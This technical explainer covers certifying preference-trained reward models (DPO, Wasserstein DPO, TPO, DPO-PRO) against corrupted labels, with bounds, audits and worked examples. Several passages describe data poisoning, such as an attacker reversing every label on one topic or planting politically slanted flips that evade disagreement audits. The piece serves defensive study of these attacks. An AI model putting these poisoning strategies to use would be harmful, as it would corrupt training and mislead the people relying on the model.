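The critical radius is the smallest average transport cost, across the models in the family, of moving clean records to where a model's loss is highest. It is zero if the family includes w = 0, whose loss is 0.69 everywhere, so a builder has to set a minimum length for the weights. A useful radius has to be below the critical radius, because at or above it, at least one model's worst-case loss under the clean distribution equals the highest possible loss, which makes the bound for that model uninformative.

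The theorem assumes an uncorrupted sample, but applying the triangle inequality once more extends it to corrupted data. A ball of radius κα + s around the recorded data contains the ball of radius s around the clean sample. If the smaller ball gives a valid bound, so does the larger one, even when the clean distribution lies outside both. This step requires an ordinary distance as the ground cost, because squared distances violate the triangle inequality.

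The constants are the weak point. C is at least

48 × (L + 1/λ₀) × (D + 2/λ₀),

where L is the highest possible loss, D is the Dudley entropy and λ₀ is a lower limit on the variable λ in the worst-case formula. Take feature differences of length at most 2 and weights of length at most 5, so that L is about 10. Suppose λ₀ is 1 and, very generously, D is zero. Then C is at least 48 × 11 × 2 = 1,056, and 100,000 comparisons require a radius of at least 3.3. With κ = 1, that budget could reverse every label three times over. The sample-size condition also fails, since it requires more than a million comparisons here. In reality D grows with the square root of the number of weights, which is 64 for 4,096 features. Le and Malick say that the structure of a particular model could give better constants, but for now the 1/√n rate explains why moderate radii can work without certifying one.

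### Handling sampling error outside the ball

A builder who trusts the features has another option, which is to let the ball cover only labels and add the sampling error to the loss. The label-only worst-case loss, with ρ = κα, bounds the clean loss on the recorded pairs. A standard result in learning theory then extends this to new pairs from the same source. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every linear model with weights no longer than B, the clean loss on new pairs is at most

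clean loss on the recorded pairs + 2BR/√n + L√(log(1/δ)/(2n)),

where R is the greatest length of a feature difference. For B = 5, R = 2, L = 10, δ = 0.05 and n = 100,000, the two added terms are 0.063 and 0.039, or 0.10 together. The number of features doesn't appear in the formula. The builder has to fix B in advance, and the features have to come from a frozen model that did not learn from these comparisons.

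The result is far tighter than the ball-based bounds because it doesn't rely on the opponent's hypothetical feature moves to account for sampling error. However, it doesn't protect against altered text or new kinds of prompt, which a ball with feature moves can do.

*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also separates the two kinds of error, but keeps both inside the set of distributions. The opponent first moves the data within a Wasserstein budget, then reweights the result within a second budget measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities two distributions assign to the same outcomes. The guarantee holds for every model, and its failure probability falls exponentially with n. But the second budget must exceed a multiple of the number of small balls needed to cover the data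 space, divided by n. In 30 dimensions, covering a ball with balls of half its radius takes at least a billion. With 100,000 comparisons, the required budget is then above 10,000, far too large to exclude anything of interest. Liu and colleagues say that real data often have low intrinsic dimension, but the figures they cite for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, are 26 to 43.

### Covering the clean distribution or learning quickly

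A larger radius makes the certificate safer but training less accurate. Sahu and Wells studied this trade-off for robust versions of DPO and REBEL, a method that trains a language model by regression on reward differences. They measured how quickly the learned weights approach, as the sample grows, those that robust training would choose with unlimited data.

With a Wasserstein radius proportional to 1/n, the error in the weights falls in proportion to n^(−1/2), the same rate as in ordinary training. That radius shrinks much faster than the distance between a sample and the distribution it came from, so the ball isn't guaranteed to contain that distribution. Radii large enough to contain it gave an error rate of n^(−1/4) in their analysis. Halving the error takes four times as much data at the faster rate and sixteen times as much at the slower one.

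The difference comes from how far robust training can move the minimum of the loss. Robust training adds at most Δ, roughly proportional to ρ, to the average loss. The loss is approximately quadratic near its minimum, so this addition can move the lowest point sideways by an amount proportional to √Δ. The shift can therefore be of order n^(−1/2) for a radius of 1/n and n^(−1/4) for a radius of 1/√n.

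Sahu and Wells list the slower rate under coverage among their proved results, but in the theoretical section they only hypothesise that no faster rate is possible. They illustrate the trade-off in a simulation with 15 groups of users. Radii calibrated to cover the true mix of groups slowed learning towards n^(−1/4), while radii proportional to 1/n² restored the faster rate but lost coverage. The simulation measured distance by the chi-squared divergence between group proportions and contained no corrupted labels, so it supports the general trade-off but not the Wasserstein rates.

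For high-dimensional data they recommend smoothed Wasserstein distances, which need a radius of only about 1/√n for coverage in any dimension. But Le and Malick show that when they smooth the distance with an entropy term, the worst-case loss bounds a substitute for the clean loss rather than the clean loss itself.

With corrupted labels, the radius can't shrink to zero as the dataset grows. More data from the same annotators reduces s, but κα stays the same if the corrupted share is constant. At α = 5% and κ = 1, the radius never falls below 0.05. More data therefore barely tightens the certificate once sampling error is small compared with the assumed corruption.

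### Estimating the corrupted share

The most direct way to bound α is to draw a random sample of comparisons and have a trusted expert relabel them without seeing the original labels. If 37 of 1,000 labels differ, the disagreement rate for the whole dataset is below 5% with 95% confidence. An attacker can't evade this check by concentrating flips in one topic, provided that the builder draws the sample after the labels are final and the attacker can't influence the expert. However, the sample may still contain too few comparisons from a small topic to reveal that every label there is wrong.

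The expert's choices define the clean distribution in this procedure, so if the expert shares the annotators' biases, the certificate bounds the loss on equally biased labels. *Whose Gold?* (2026) shows that it matters whose labels serve as the reference, using MultiPref, a dataset labelled by both crowd workers and screened domain experts. Three language models used as judges all agreed more often with the crowd majority than with the expert majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Crowd and expert labels still ranked a set of models in the same order, so comparing the rankings alone would not reveal the difference.

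Repeated labels are a cheaper way to estimate the error rate. If annotators make mistakes independently with probability e and would otherwise always agree, two labels for the same pair differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so a disagreement rate of 18% implies an error rate of 10%. This estimate misses errors that repeat across labels, such as those caused by a shared bias or by an annotator who lies consistently.

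Published disagreement rates are harder still to use, because they measure different things:

- *Omni-Reward* (2025), which trains reward models for several media, dropped 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree on the better output, even though each comparison came with a written criterion.
- For corrections to grammar, *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) used three language-model judges and checked 100 of their verdicts with four people. The people reached a consensus on 62% of the pairs where the judges were unanimous and on 38% of those where the judges had split.
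- *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) repeated its labelling with four language-model judges. The preferred answer stayed the same in 91.7% of pairs and reversed in only 1.2%.

Reading these figures as estimates of α would allow any value from 1.2% to 62%. The lowest figure comes from language models, which may share biases. The highest is the share of the split pairs on which the people reached no consensus, and these pairs may have had no clearly better answer.

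### Why disagreement is not corruption

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an honest annotator chooses the better response 73% of the time when the reward gap is 1, so two honest annotators disagree with probability 2 × 0.73 × 0.27, or 39%. The disagreement rate is 50% at a gap of 0 and 9% at a gap of 3. A dataset made up mostly of pairs with small gaps can therefore have a disagreement rate near 50% even if no labels are corrupted.

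*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a consistency check to separate labelling errors from differences of opinion. If an annotator prefers one response but gives it a lower quality grade than the other, the check counts the record as an error. If two annotators prefer the same response but grade the rejected one differently, one as "normal" and the other as "bad", that is a difference of opinion. The check catches careless records but would miss deliberately false ones that are consistent. For some comparisons, there may be no stable answer to recover. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, relabelled a set of human-verified comparisons and found that new human labels matched the verified ones less often than labels from a language model guided by human examples did. It concluded that some preferences are inherently ill-defined.

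Subtracting the disagreement expected between honest people and treating the remainder as corruption can miss deliberate flips. Suppose honest people split evenly on a set of pairs, and an attacker flips half the labels so that all of them favour the response with a particular political slant. A fresh honest judge disagrees with 50% of the labels, the same rate as before the attack, so the subtraction gives zero. However, every disagreement is now against the slanted response, so an audit should record which response each side preferred as well as how often they differed.

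The safe alternative is to set α to the whole rate of disagreement with the expert. If the expert had relabelled every recorded pair, the relabelled pairs would be a sample from the clean distribution, and the distance from the recorded data to that sample would be at most κ times the disagreement rate. This keeps the certificate valid but counts ordinary variation between honest labels as corruption. With no corruption and a reward gap of 1 on every pair, the builder would still have to allow for 39% of labels being flipped.

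### Why cross-validation does not calibrate the certificate

Practitioners often choose a setting such as ρ by cross-validation. They train on part of the data with several values and keep the value with the lowest loss on the rest. When the data is corrupted, the held-out labels contain the same corruption as the training labels.

Suppose an attacker reversed every comparison on a topic that makes up 5% of the data. Two models differ only on that topic, where one has learned the reversed labels with a margin of 3 and the other has a margin of 0. On held-out recorded data, the first model's average loss is lower by 0.05 × (0.69 − 0.05), or 0.03. On clean data, it is higher by 0.05 × (3.05 − 0.69), or 0.12. Cross-validation therefore selects the model that learned the reversed labels. It also tends to select small radii when data are plentiful, because the held-out records come from the same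 corrupted source and a model trained in the ordinary way already predicts them well.

Even without an attack, cross-validation selects the radius that predicts best, and that radius may be smaller than κα + s, the minimum required for the certificate. Le and Malick call efficient procedures for selecting ρ an important subject for further research.

The builder can measure a finished model's loss directly on the expert's audit sample. If the losses have a standard deviation of 0.8, 1,000 clean comparisons not used in training are enough to estimate the average loss to within about 0.05, which is often tighter than the certificate. But this estimate applies only to the model tested, or to a few models with a suitable correction. Training can minimise the worst-case bound because it covers every model in the family at once.

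### A numerical budget

This example has 100,000 comparisons with κ = 1, feature differences of length at most 2, and an audit that puts α below 5%. The trained model has weights of length 5 and an average loss of 0.40 on the recorded labels. None of its margins exceeds 5, and the largest 5% of them average 4. The table compares four ways of setting the radius. Where features can move, it uses the worst-case formula with λ = 5, so each unit of radius adds 5 to the loss.

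| Treatment of sampling error | Radius ρ | Bound on clean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ball contains the clean distribution, constants set to 1 | 0.05 + 0.997 = 1.05 | 5.6 |
| Le and Malick's theorem with generous constants | at least 0.05 + 3.3 = 3.4 | None, because the sample is too small |
| Radius of 1/√n with the constant set to 1, which no theorem supports | 0.05 + 0.003 = 0.053 | 0.67 |
| Labels only, with sampling error added to the loss | 0.05 | 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.70 |

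Only the last row gives a proven bound of practical size. The audit and the sampling bound can each fail with probability 5%, so the bound of 0.70 holds with probability at least 90%. The bound is still slightly above 0.69, the loss of a model that gives every response the same reward.

Most of what remains comes from the assumed corrupted share, α. Suppose the largest 2%, 10% and 20% of the margins average 4.5, 3.5 and 3. The label-only bound is then 0.59 at α = 2%, 0.85 at 10% and 1.10 at 20%. Ten times as many comparisons would lower each of these by only about 0.07. A more careful audit that lowered the limit on α from 5% to 2% would reduce the bound by 0.11. Robust training can reduce it further by shrinking the largest margins, but this raises the average loss on the recorded labels.

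## Training a large model with an approximate worst case

The bounds so far apply to a linear reward model on frozen features. When training adjusts a whole neural network, nobody can compute the exact worst-case loss over a ball that allows features to move, so robust methods at this scale train on a substitute that takes less compute. Only some of these substitutes still support a certificate.

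### Why the exact worst case is out of reach

For any model, linear or not, the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball equals the lowest value, over all λ ≥ 0, of

λρ + average over the records z of the maximum, over all possible records z′, of [loss at z′ − λ × cost of changing z into z′].

This duality replaces one search over distributions with a separate search around each record. The opponent may pick any replacement for the record but incurs a penalty of λ per unit of transport. In the linear case, when λ ≥ ‖w‖\*, moving the features never raises the loss by more than the penalty, so the opponent only needs to choose the label.

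A neural network's loss can have many peaks as its input varies. Gradient ascent from the recorded features climbs to a nearby peak but can't rule out a higher one further away. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) study image classifiers in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* and accept that they can't compute the exact worst-case loss for sufficiently expressive networks. A search that misses the highest peak underestimates the worst-case loss, which is unsafe because a certificate needs a figure that is exact or too high.

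A safe alternative, in principle, is to prove that the loss never rises by more than L per unit of movement. Replacing ‖w‖\* with L in the linear formula then gives an upper bound on the network's worst-case loss. The simplest way to prove such a limit is to multiply together the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch distances. If 30 layers each at most double distances, L is about a billion, and a radius of 0.05 adds about 50 million to the bound.

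These difficulties come from the features. Reversing a label changes the loss by the margin in any model, so the worst case over labels alone can be computed exactly for a network of any size by sorting the margins at the given weights. Minimising it over the weights is harder than in the linear case because the problem is no longer convex.

### Replacing the search with a gradient penalty

If the radius is small, records can move only short distances on average, and the loss is approximately linear near each one. Let gᵢ be the length of the gradient at record i, which is the slope of the loss in the direction where it rises fastest. Moving the record a distance tᵢ in that direction raises its loss by about gᵢtᵢ.

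The Wasserstein distance in the earlier sections averages the transport cost. The order-2 version squares each distance, averages the squares and takes the root. With a radius ρ, the root mean square of the distances tᵢ can then be at most ρ. The opponent does best by moving each record in proportion to its slope, which raises the average loss by about

ρ × √(average of gᵢ²).

Bai and colleagues prove that the error in this approximation becomes negligible relative to ρ as ρ approaches zero. Their ground cost is infinite for any change of label, so the result covers only changes to features. They use the approximation to attack image classifiers and to bound the classifiers' accuracy, and leave its use in training to later work.

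### How Wasserstein DPO works

Xu and colleagues define their ball as a set of distributions over whole records, each with a prompt, two responses and a label, and aim to minimise the worst-case DPO loss over it. Adversarial training often alternates between updating a trainer and updating an opponent, but they found no direct way to do that here, because the opponent's distribution has no parameters to adjust and the dataset has no samples from the other distributions in the ball.

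They turned instead to a theorem by Gao, Chen and Kleywegt. For an order-2 ball whose radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the minimum worst-case loss differs from the minimum of the average loss plus the gradient penalty by an amount of order 1/n. Each training step in Wasserstein DPO therefore does the following:

1. Compute the ordinary DPO loss.
2. Compute the gradient of each record's loss with respect to the record itself, and multiply the root mean square of the gradient lengths by a setting ρ₀.
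3. Add the two and adjust the weights to lower the sum.

The appendix describes two changes that made this workable. Tokens are integers and have no gradient, so Xu and colleagues take the gradient at the output of the embedding layer, where the network has turned each token into a list of numbers. Each processor also handles too few records at a time to give a stable root mean square, so they drop the square root and add ρ₀gᵢ² to each record's loss separately. They justify this by noting that √x is less than x when x is above 1, so the new penalty is larger. But when x is below 1, the new penalty is smaller. For example, if the root mean square is 0.1, the penalty falls from 0.1ρ₀ to 0.01ρ₀.

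The squared penalty can be interpreted using the dual formula. With a squared cost and a fixed λ, moving a record by t gains the opponent about gᵢt − λt², which is at most gᵢ²/(4λ). The penalty ρ₀gᵢ² therefore corresponds to λ = 1/(4ρ₀), with each record moving by 2ρ₀gᵢ. The effective radius is then 2ρ₀ times the root mean square of the gradients, rather than ρ₀ itself, so it changes during training. At ρ₀ = 0.005 and a root mean square of 1, the effective radius is 0.01.

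### Why the penalty misses wrong labels

A gradient at the embedding layer changes the text but not the label. The ball that Xu and colleagues define also allows label changes, although they don't specify the distance between an example and the same example with its label flipped. Label changes can drop out of the approximation because the radius shrinks.

If reversing one label moves a record a distance κ, reversing a share α of the labels moves the dataset at most κ√α in the order-2 distance. A radius of c/√n therefore allows a share of at most c²/(κ²n), or c²/κ² labels in total, regardless of n. If c equals κ, the opponent can reverse exactly one label. One reversal among n records changes the average loss by order 1/n, the same order as the error neglected in the theorem. The approximation is accurate only for balls that allow almost no wrong labels.

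But a fixed corrupted share requires a fixed radius. For α = 5% and κ = 1, the order-2 radius must be √0.05 ≈ 0.22 to allow for any choice of flips. At that radius, the theorem does not bound the gap between the penalty and the worst case.

For a linear reward model, gᵢ is ‖w‖/(1 + exp(m)), which makes the penalty easy to compare with the damage from a reversed label. The table uses ‖w‖ = 1.

| Margin m | Slope of the loss, gᵢ | Loss added by reversing the label |
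|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.88 | −2 |

The gradient penalty is largest where the model disagrees with the label and nearly vanishes where the model confidently agrees with it, which is where reversing the label does the most damage. In a network, the slope of the loss with respect to the embeddings is the same function of the margin, multiplied by how fast the margin changes with the embeddings, so a large margin still shrinks the penalty.

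The ten margins from the section on flip prices, from 4 down to −1.5, have an average loss of 0.48. At κ = 1, the order-2 radius must be √0.2 = 0.45 to cover the reversal of a fifth of the labels. The penalty is this radius times the root mean square of the slopes, 0.40, so it adds 0.18 and the estimated worst case is 0.66. But reversing the two largest margins stays within the ball and gives a loss of 1.18, so the estimate can't serve as a certificate.

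The method could be extended to labels. If the label can take any value between 0 and 1, the DPO loss is linear in the label, with a slope equal to the size of the reward gap. Penalising that slope would discourage large margins, much as the label-only penalties do. Xu and colleagues don't implement such a penalty.

### What the convergence theorem says

Xu and colleagues also prove a theorem about the exact worst-case objective, for language models whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distance between the fitted weights and the robust optimum is at most

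K√(8 log(2/δ)/n) / (γμ).

Here K is the highest possible loss, γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves, and μ is a lower limit on coverage that must hold for every distribution in the ball. Coverage is the average squared size of the feature differences in the direction where they vary least. The distance itself shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4).

The robust optimum is the set of weights that minimises the worst-case loss around the distribution that produced the recorded data. If 20% of the labels are corrupted, that distribution includes the corruption, so more data brings the model closer to the robust optimum for corrupted data. The theorem doesn't cover the clean optimum. It also concerns the weights rather than the loss, so it doesn't replace the certificate.

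The theorem's constants are large. With β = 0.1, a weight vector of length at most 5, 100,000 comparisons and only ten features, the theorem puts the fitted weights within 9.3 of the robust optimum with 95% probability, even with the best possible coverage. This is only slightly tighter than the limit of 10 that already holds for the distance between any two permitted weight vectors.

The coverage condition also limits the radius. If there are 4,096 features and each response's feature vector has length at most 1, the average squared feature difference in some direction is at most 4/4,096, or about 0.001. If features can move freely, an opponent with an order-2 radius of about 0.03 can erase all variation in that direction and make μ zero. The theorem then requires a radius below about 0.03, but covering 5% of labels at κ = 1 requires a radius of 0.22.

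The proof also seems to have a gap. It bounds the difference between the worst-case loss on the sample and in the population for weights fixed in advance, then applies that bound to the fitted weights, which depend on the sample. Closing the gap requires a bound that holds for all weights at once. Jian and Yang use one in their theorem for TPO, which has the same n^(−1/4) rate but includes an extra term that grows with the number of features.

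### Experiments with shifted preferences

Xu and colleagues tested whether a model trained on one set of preferences still does well under another. In the first experiment, they trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to score text for five emotions and used these scores as rewards. A second GPT-2 wrote two continuations of each prompt, and they labelled the preferred one using a mixture of the "anger" and "fear" scores, weighted mostly towards fear. For the test, they moved the weight towards anger. DPO did best near the training mixture and got much worse as the weight shifted, while Wasserstein DPO and the KL variant stayed roughly level.

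The second experiment used ArmoRM, a reward model that rates responses on 19 qualities, such as honesty and verbosity. The researchers labelled pairs of responses by an equal mixture of two qualities, trained a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters, and tested it on five measures, three of which were not used in training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five measures for each of the three mixtures tested.

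For the third, a LLaMA model wrote ten responses to each prompt in HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset. The responses with the highest and lowest overall ArmoRM scores formed a pair. The table gives results on two of the six benchmarks used to test the trained models, with ranges where the researchers tried two settings.

| Model size | Benchmark | DPO | Wasserstein DPO | KL variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
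| 1 billion | Instruction following | 0.48 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.53–0.56 |
| 3 billion | Instruction following | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 8 billion | Instruction following | 0.62 | not run | 0.72–0.75 |
| 1 billion | Mathematics | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 3 billion | Mathematics | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 8 billion | Mathematics | 0.03 | not run | 0.22–0.24 |

On the other four benchmarks, the three methods scored within 0.02 of each other at 3 billion parameters. At 8 billion, the KL variant's score on multistep reasoning fell from 0.44 to between 0.34 and 0.36. Xu and colleagues did not run Wasserstein DPO at this size because its second gradient computation was too computationally demanding, and they give no error bars for the other results.

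These experiments contain no flipped labels. A reward function supplied every training label, and the tests used either a different reward function or an unrelated benchmark. Good results under a shift in preferences don't imply good results when training labels are corrupted, because a shift changes many preferences consistently, whereas a corrupted label contradicts the preferences expressed in the rest of the data.

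The KL variant performs better here, but it is even less suited to wrong labels. Its Kullback-Leibler ball around a dataset contains only reweighted versions of the recorded comparisons. If a pair appears once, with the wrong label, no reweighting can produce the right one, so the ball can't contain the clean data at any radius. The algorithm gives each record a weight proportional to exp(loss/τ), where τ is a setting. At τ = 1, a record with a margin of −2 counts 7.4 times as much as one with a margin of 2. A planted label therefore gains influence when the model correctly predicts the opposite label.

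### TPO: separate budgets for groups, prompts and labels

Jian and Yang split the opponent's powers into three levels, each with its own radius. The opponent can change the proportions of different groups of records, alter the prompts, and move part of each label's probability to the other response. The label level has the closed-form penalty described in the section on flip prices. This penalty is exact for a network because it depends only on the margin.

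The prompt level uses the dual formula directly. Changing the responses has an infinite cost, and moving a prompt's embedding by δ costs half its squared length. For each record, the opponent maximises

loss at the moved embedding − (γ/2)‖δ‖²,

where γ plays the role of λ. The exact worst case requires the best γ, but finding it at every step would take too long, so Jian and Yang fix it at 0.1 or 1. That alone would be harmless, since every value of γ gives a valid upper bound.

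Two further simplifications remove the guarantee. The algorithm moves each prompt by at most √(2ρ), whereas an opponent with a pooled budget could move a few prompts much further. It also replaces the maximum with gradient ascent, which in the main experiments is a single step of size 0.001. One step can stop far short of the maximum, so the training objective may be lower than the worst case.

With a single step, the prompt level of TPO is also very similar to Wasserstein DPO. The step moves the prompt embedding by 0.001 times its gradient. To first order, training on the moved embedding changes the weights in the same way as adding 0.0005 times the squared gradient length to the loss. This is nearly the same penalty as in Wasserstein DPO, although the two methods are derived differently and TPO applies it only to the prompt. The cap matters only if the gradient is longer than about 14 at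 the smallest radius tested, or 141 at the largest. This may explain why performance rose with the prompt radius at first and then quickly levelled off.

After moving the prompts, the algorithm raises the weights of the groups with the highest losses, within the group radius, and then updates the language model. On corrupted data, this has the same drawback as the KL variant, because a group with many planted labels tends to have a high loss and so may get more weight.

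TPO's convergence theorem, like the one for Wasserstein DPO, bounds the distance to a robust optimum for the recorded distribution. It assumes the prompt search finds the true maximum, so it doesn't apply when the search takes only one ascent step. The rate also depends on the size of the smallest group. If that group makes up 3% of 100,000 comparisons, the factor n^(−1/4) is 0.135, compared with 0.056 for the whole dataset.

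### How TPO performed, including on flipped labels

Jian and Yang built a similar emotion benchmark, dividing the records into six groups. Training labels gave "anger" a weight of 0.2 and "fear" 0.8. The tests equalised the group sizes, replaced a word in the prompt with a synonym, reversed the two weights, or did all three. Jian and Yang measured how often the trained model preferred the response with the higher reward.

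With all three shifts combined, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 82.6% with DPO, 84.2% with Wasserstein DPO and 85.3% with TPO. A LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters scored 87.4%, 86.7% and 88.3%. Wasserstein DPO beat DPO on nine of the ten measures with the Qwen model but on only one with the LLaMA model, so its advantage in the original experiments may depend on the set-up. Averages over three random seeds mostly varied by less than 1.5 points, but some of these differences are also smaller than 1.5 points.

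The label penalty contributes only a minor part of the gain. When the weights on anger and fear changed, the Qwen model's accuracy was 82.9% with DPO, 83.3% with the label penalty alone, and 85.0% with the prompt perturbation alone. The label penalty also adds very little training time. In a separate training run on two processors, group weighting and prompt perturbation together added about 13.8 minutes to DPO, and the label penalty added about one more minute.

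The differences on general benchmarks were small. The 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model averaged 28.3 over six tasks with DPO, 28.0 with Wasserstein DPO and 28.8 with TPO.

Jian and Yang also tested flipped labels by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 10% to 40% of the training pairs, either at random or in the pairs with the largest reward gaps. They measured accuracy on clean data. They turned off the group and prompt levels and chose a label radius of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. The comparison included DPO and two methods designed for noisy preferences, rDPO and Dr.DPO, but not Wasserstein DPO.

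All the methods got worse as the number of flips increased. Under random flips, rDPO was best, as expected, since it assumes them, and TPO generally beat DPO. When the flips targeted the largest gaps, Dr.DPO did well at low rates and TPO was best at higher ones. TPO's result under targeted flips is useful evidence for penalising confident margins, but not for the certificate, which doesn't cover this attack. Jian and Yang chose each method's settings using clean validation data, which someone with a poisoned dataset may not have.

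### A checklist for robust training methods

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* similarly argues that the approximations in earlier robust versions of DPO may undermine their theoretical guarantees. Its method, DPO-PRO, keeps the text fixed and lets the opponent change only the probability q that people prefer the first response. The opponent can move q by up to √(ρq(1 − q)), which is about 0.14 in either direction when q = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1. It picks the more harmful end of this range, as in the method of Li and colleagues.

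This calculation is exact and takes almost no extra time. But when a pair has only one recorded choice, q is 1 or 0, so the permitted movement is zero and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. To get any protection with single labels, the builder has to soften them first, for example by replacing 1 with 0.95. DPO-PRO is therefore better suited to data with several votes per pair, or with scores from a language model.

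For any method of this kind, it helps to ask which of four descriptions fits the number that training minimises.

- **Exact worst case:** the number equals the highest average loss over the stated set. It is a certificate if the set contains the clean distribution.
- **Upper bound:** the number is never below the worst case. It supports the same certificate but may be too loose to use.
- **Asymptotic approximation:** the error vanishes as the radius shrinks. At any particular radius the number may be too low, so it certifies nothing.
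- **Heuristic:** nobody has proved how the number relates to the worst case. The method may still train a better model.

| Method | What the opponent can change | Description | Covers a completely reversed label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear reward model with finite κ | Labels and features | Exact | Yes |
| Label-only worst case with a pooled budget, any network | Labels | Exact for given weights | Yes |
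| DPO-PRO | Preference probabilities | Exact | No, if each pair has a single unsoftened label |
| Linear formula with a proven slope limit L, any network | Labels and features | Upper bound, usually far too loose | Yes |
| TPO with fixed γ, no cap and a complete search | Groups, prompts and part of each label | Upper bound | No, if the label radius is below 1 |
| TPO as run | The same | Heuristic, apart from the exact label penalty | No, if the label radius is below 1 |
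| Wasserstein DPO with the square root | Text embeddings | Asymptotic approximation | No |
| Wasserstein DPO as run | Text embeddings | Heuristic | No |
| KL variant as run | Weights of recorded comparisons | Heuristic | No |

A builder can certify a model trained with a heuristic, because the certificate doesn't depend on how the weights were found. One way is to collect 10,000 new comparisons after training, sort the model's margins on them, and compute the label-only worst case for an assumed limit on the corrupted share α. The result bounds the clean loss on those pairs. If the loss can't exceed 10, adding 0.12 for sampling error extends the bound to new pairs from the same source with 95% probability. The 0.12 doesn't depend on the number of features or the length of the weights, because the model was fixed before the comparisons were collected. The new labels may also be corrupted,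 so the bound still depends on the assumed limit on α.

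## Reading the certificate: how the bound can hold while the model is wrong

Even when the assumed limit on α is correct and the bound is low, the model may get every comparison on some topic wrong. The example in this section is invented, with numbers simple enough to check by hand.

### Ten thousand comparisons and one corrupted topic

A dataset has 10,000 comparisons, of which 9,800 are ordinary. In those, 9,335 labels (95.26%) favour the better response, and the other 465 are honest choices of the worse one. The remaining 200 comparisons concern a single topic, and all their clean labels favour the better response. An attacker reverses 150 of these labels, so the recorded labels on the topic favour the worse response by 150 to 50. The corrupted share of the dataset, α, is 1.5%.

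The reward model has one coefficient for ordinary comparisons and another for comparisons on the topic. Each coefficient is the better response's reward minus the worse response's in that group, so a negative coefficient means the model scores the worse response higher. Only labels can change. With κ = 1 and ρ = 0.015, the opponent can reverse at most as many labels as the attacker did, so the ball contains the clean data. The bound covers only these 10,000 pairs, which leaves sampling error aside.

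Standard training sets each gap to the log of the recorded odds, which is log(9,335/465) = 3.00 for ordinary comparisons and log(50/150) = −1.10 for the topic. In robust training, the opponent reverses 150 of the 9,335 ordinary labels that favour the better response. This lowers the odds to 9,185 to 615 and the ordinary gap to 2.70, while the topic gap stays at −1.10.

| Group | Share of data | Average loss on recorded labels | Average loss on clean labels |
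|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Topic | 2% | 0.562 | 1.386 |
| All | 100% | 0.200 | 0.217 |

The worst-case loss is 0.200 + 0.015 × 2.70 = 0.241. The clean loss is 0.217, so the certificate holds by a margin of 0.024. Both losses are far below 0.69, the loss of a model that gives every response the same reward. But the trained model ranks all 200 topic comparisons wrongly, and its clean loss on them is twice that of the equal-reward model.

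The bound also can't be used to choose between models, because the model with the lower worst-case loss can be the wrong one. Suppose a second model has the same ordinary gap of 2.70 but a correct gap of +1.10 on the topic. Its clean loss is lower, at 0.195, but its worst-case loss is higher, at 0.252, because its predictions conflict with the 150 planted labels.

### Why the opponent leaves the topic alone

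Reversing an ordinary label that matches the model's prediction raises the total loss by 2.70. Reversing a planted topic label back to its clean value raises it by only 1.10, because the model is less confident about those labels. The opponent therefore uses all 150 flips on ordinary comparisons, which adds 0.041 to the average loss. Restoring the clean data would also take 150 flips but would add only 0.016, and the difference is the slack in the certificate.

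Robust training lowers the model's confidence where the opponent attacks, which in this example is on ordinary comparisons, where all the labels are uncorrupted. It does nothing about the topic, and it ends with a slightly higher clean loss than ordinary training, 0.217 against 0.215.

A larger radius doesn't fix this. The next table gives the result of robust training at several radii.

| Radius ρ | Ordinary gap | Topic gap | Worst-case loss | Clean loss |
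|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | −1.10 | 0.198 | 0.215 |
| 0.015 | 2.70 | −1.10 | 0.241 | 0.217 |
| 0.1 | 1.74 | −1.10 | 0.425 | 0.267 |
| 0.1985 | 1.10 | −1.10 | 0.562 | 0.361 |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | −0.61 | 0.648 | 0.474 |
| 0.4485 or more | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The topic gap doesn't change until the opponent can reverse almost a fifth of the dataset's labels. After that, the two gaps shrink together. At a radius of 0.4485, the opponent can make both groups' labels split evenly, so the trainer's best option is to give every response the same reward.

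No radius makes the topic gap positive. If a model ranks the topic correctly, switching the sign of its topic coefficient reduces the number of recorded topic labels it disagrees with from 150 to 50. At any radius, the opponent can leave the correct model disagreeing with at least as many topic labels as the switched model, so the correct model's worst-case loss is never lower.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues observed the same collapse in a simulation with 100 clean records and ten features, where the weights were close to zero for any radius of 0.1 or more. In another of their simulations, accuracy rose with the radius until the ball was large enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence, then fell.

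### What a low average allows

If a group makes up a share p of the data, a bound B on the average loss implies only that the group's average loss is at most B/p. The topic makes up 2% of the data, so its limit is 0.241/0.02, or about 12. A pair that the model ranks wrongly has a loss of at least 0.69, so the bound could rule out a completely misranked topic only if it were below 0.02 × 0.69 = 0.014. No model can achieve a bound that low, because honest disagreement on the ordinary comparisons alone adds 0.187 to the average loss.

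A reward model can fit small groups' preferences poorly even without an attack. *PAFO* (2026) trains reward models for groups with different preferences. It treats a model trained on pooled data as a model of the majority, since the majority supplies most of the training signal, and then trains it further on each minority group's data to produce a separate model for that group.

Errors in real reward models also concentrate on particular features of the text. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on several such features and found that the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. A model can therefore do well on average over a broad dataset and still be unreliable wherever one of these features decides the comparison.

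### Corruption comes before training

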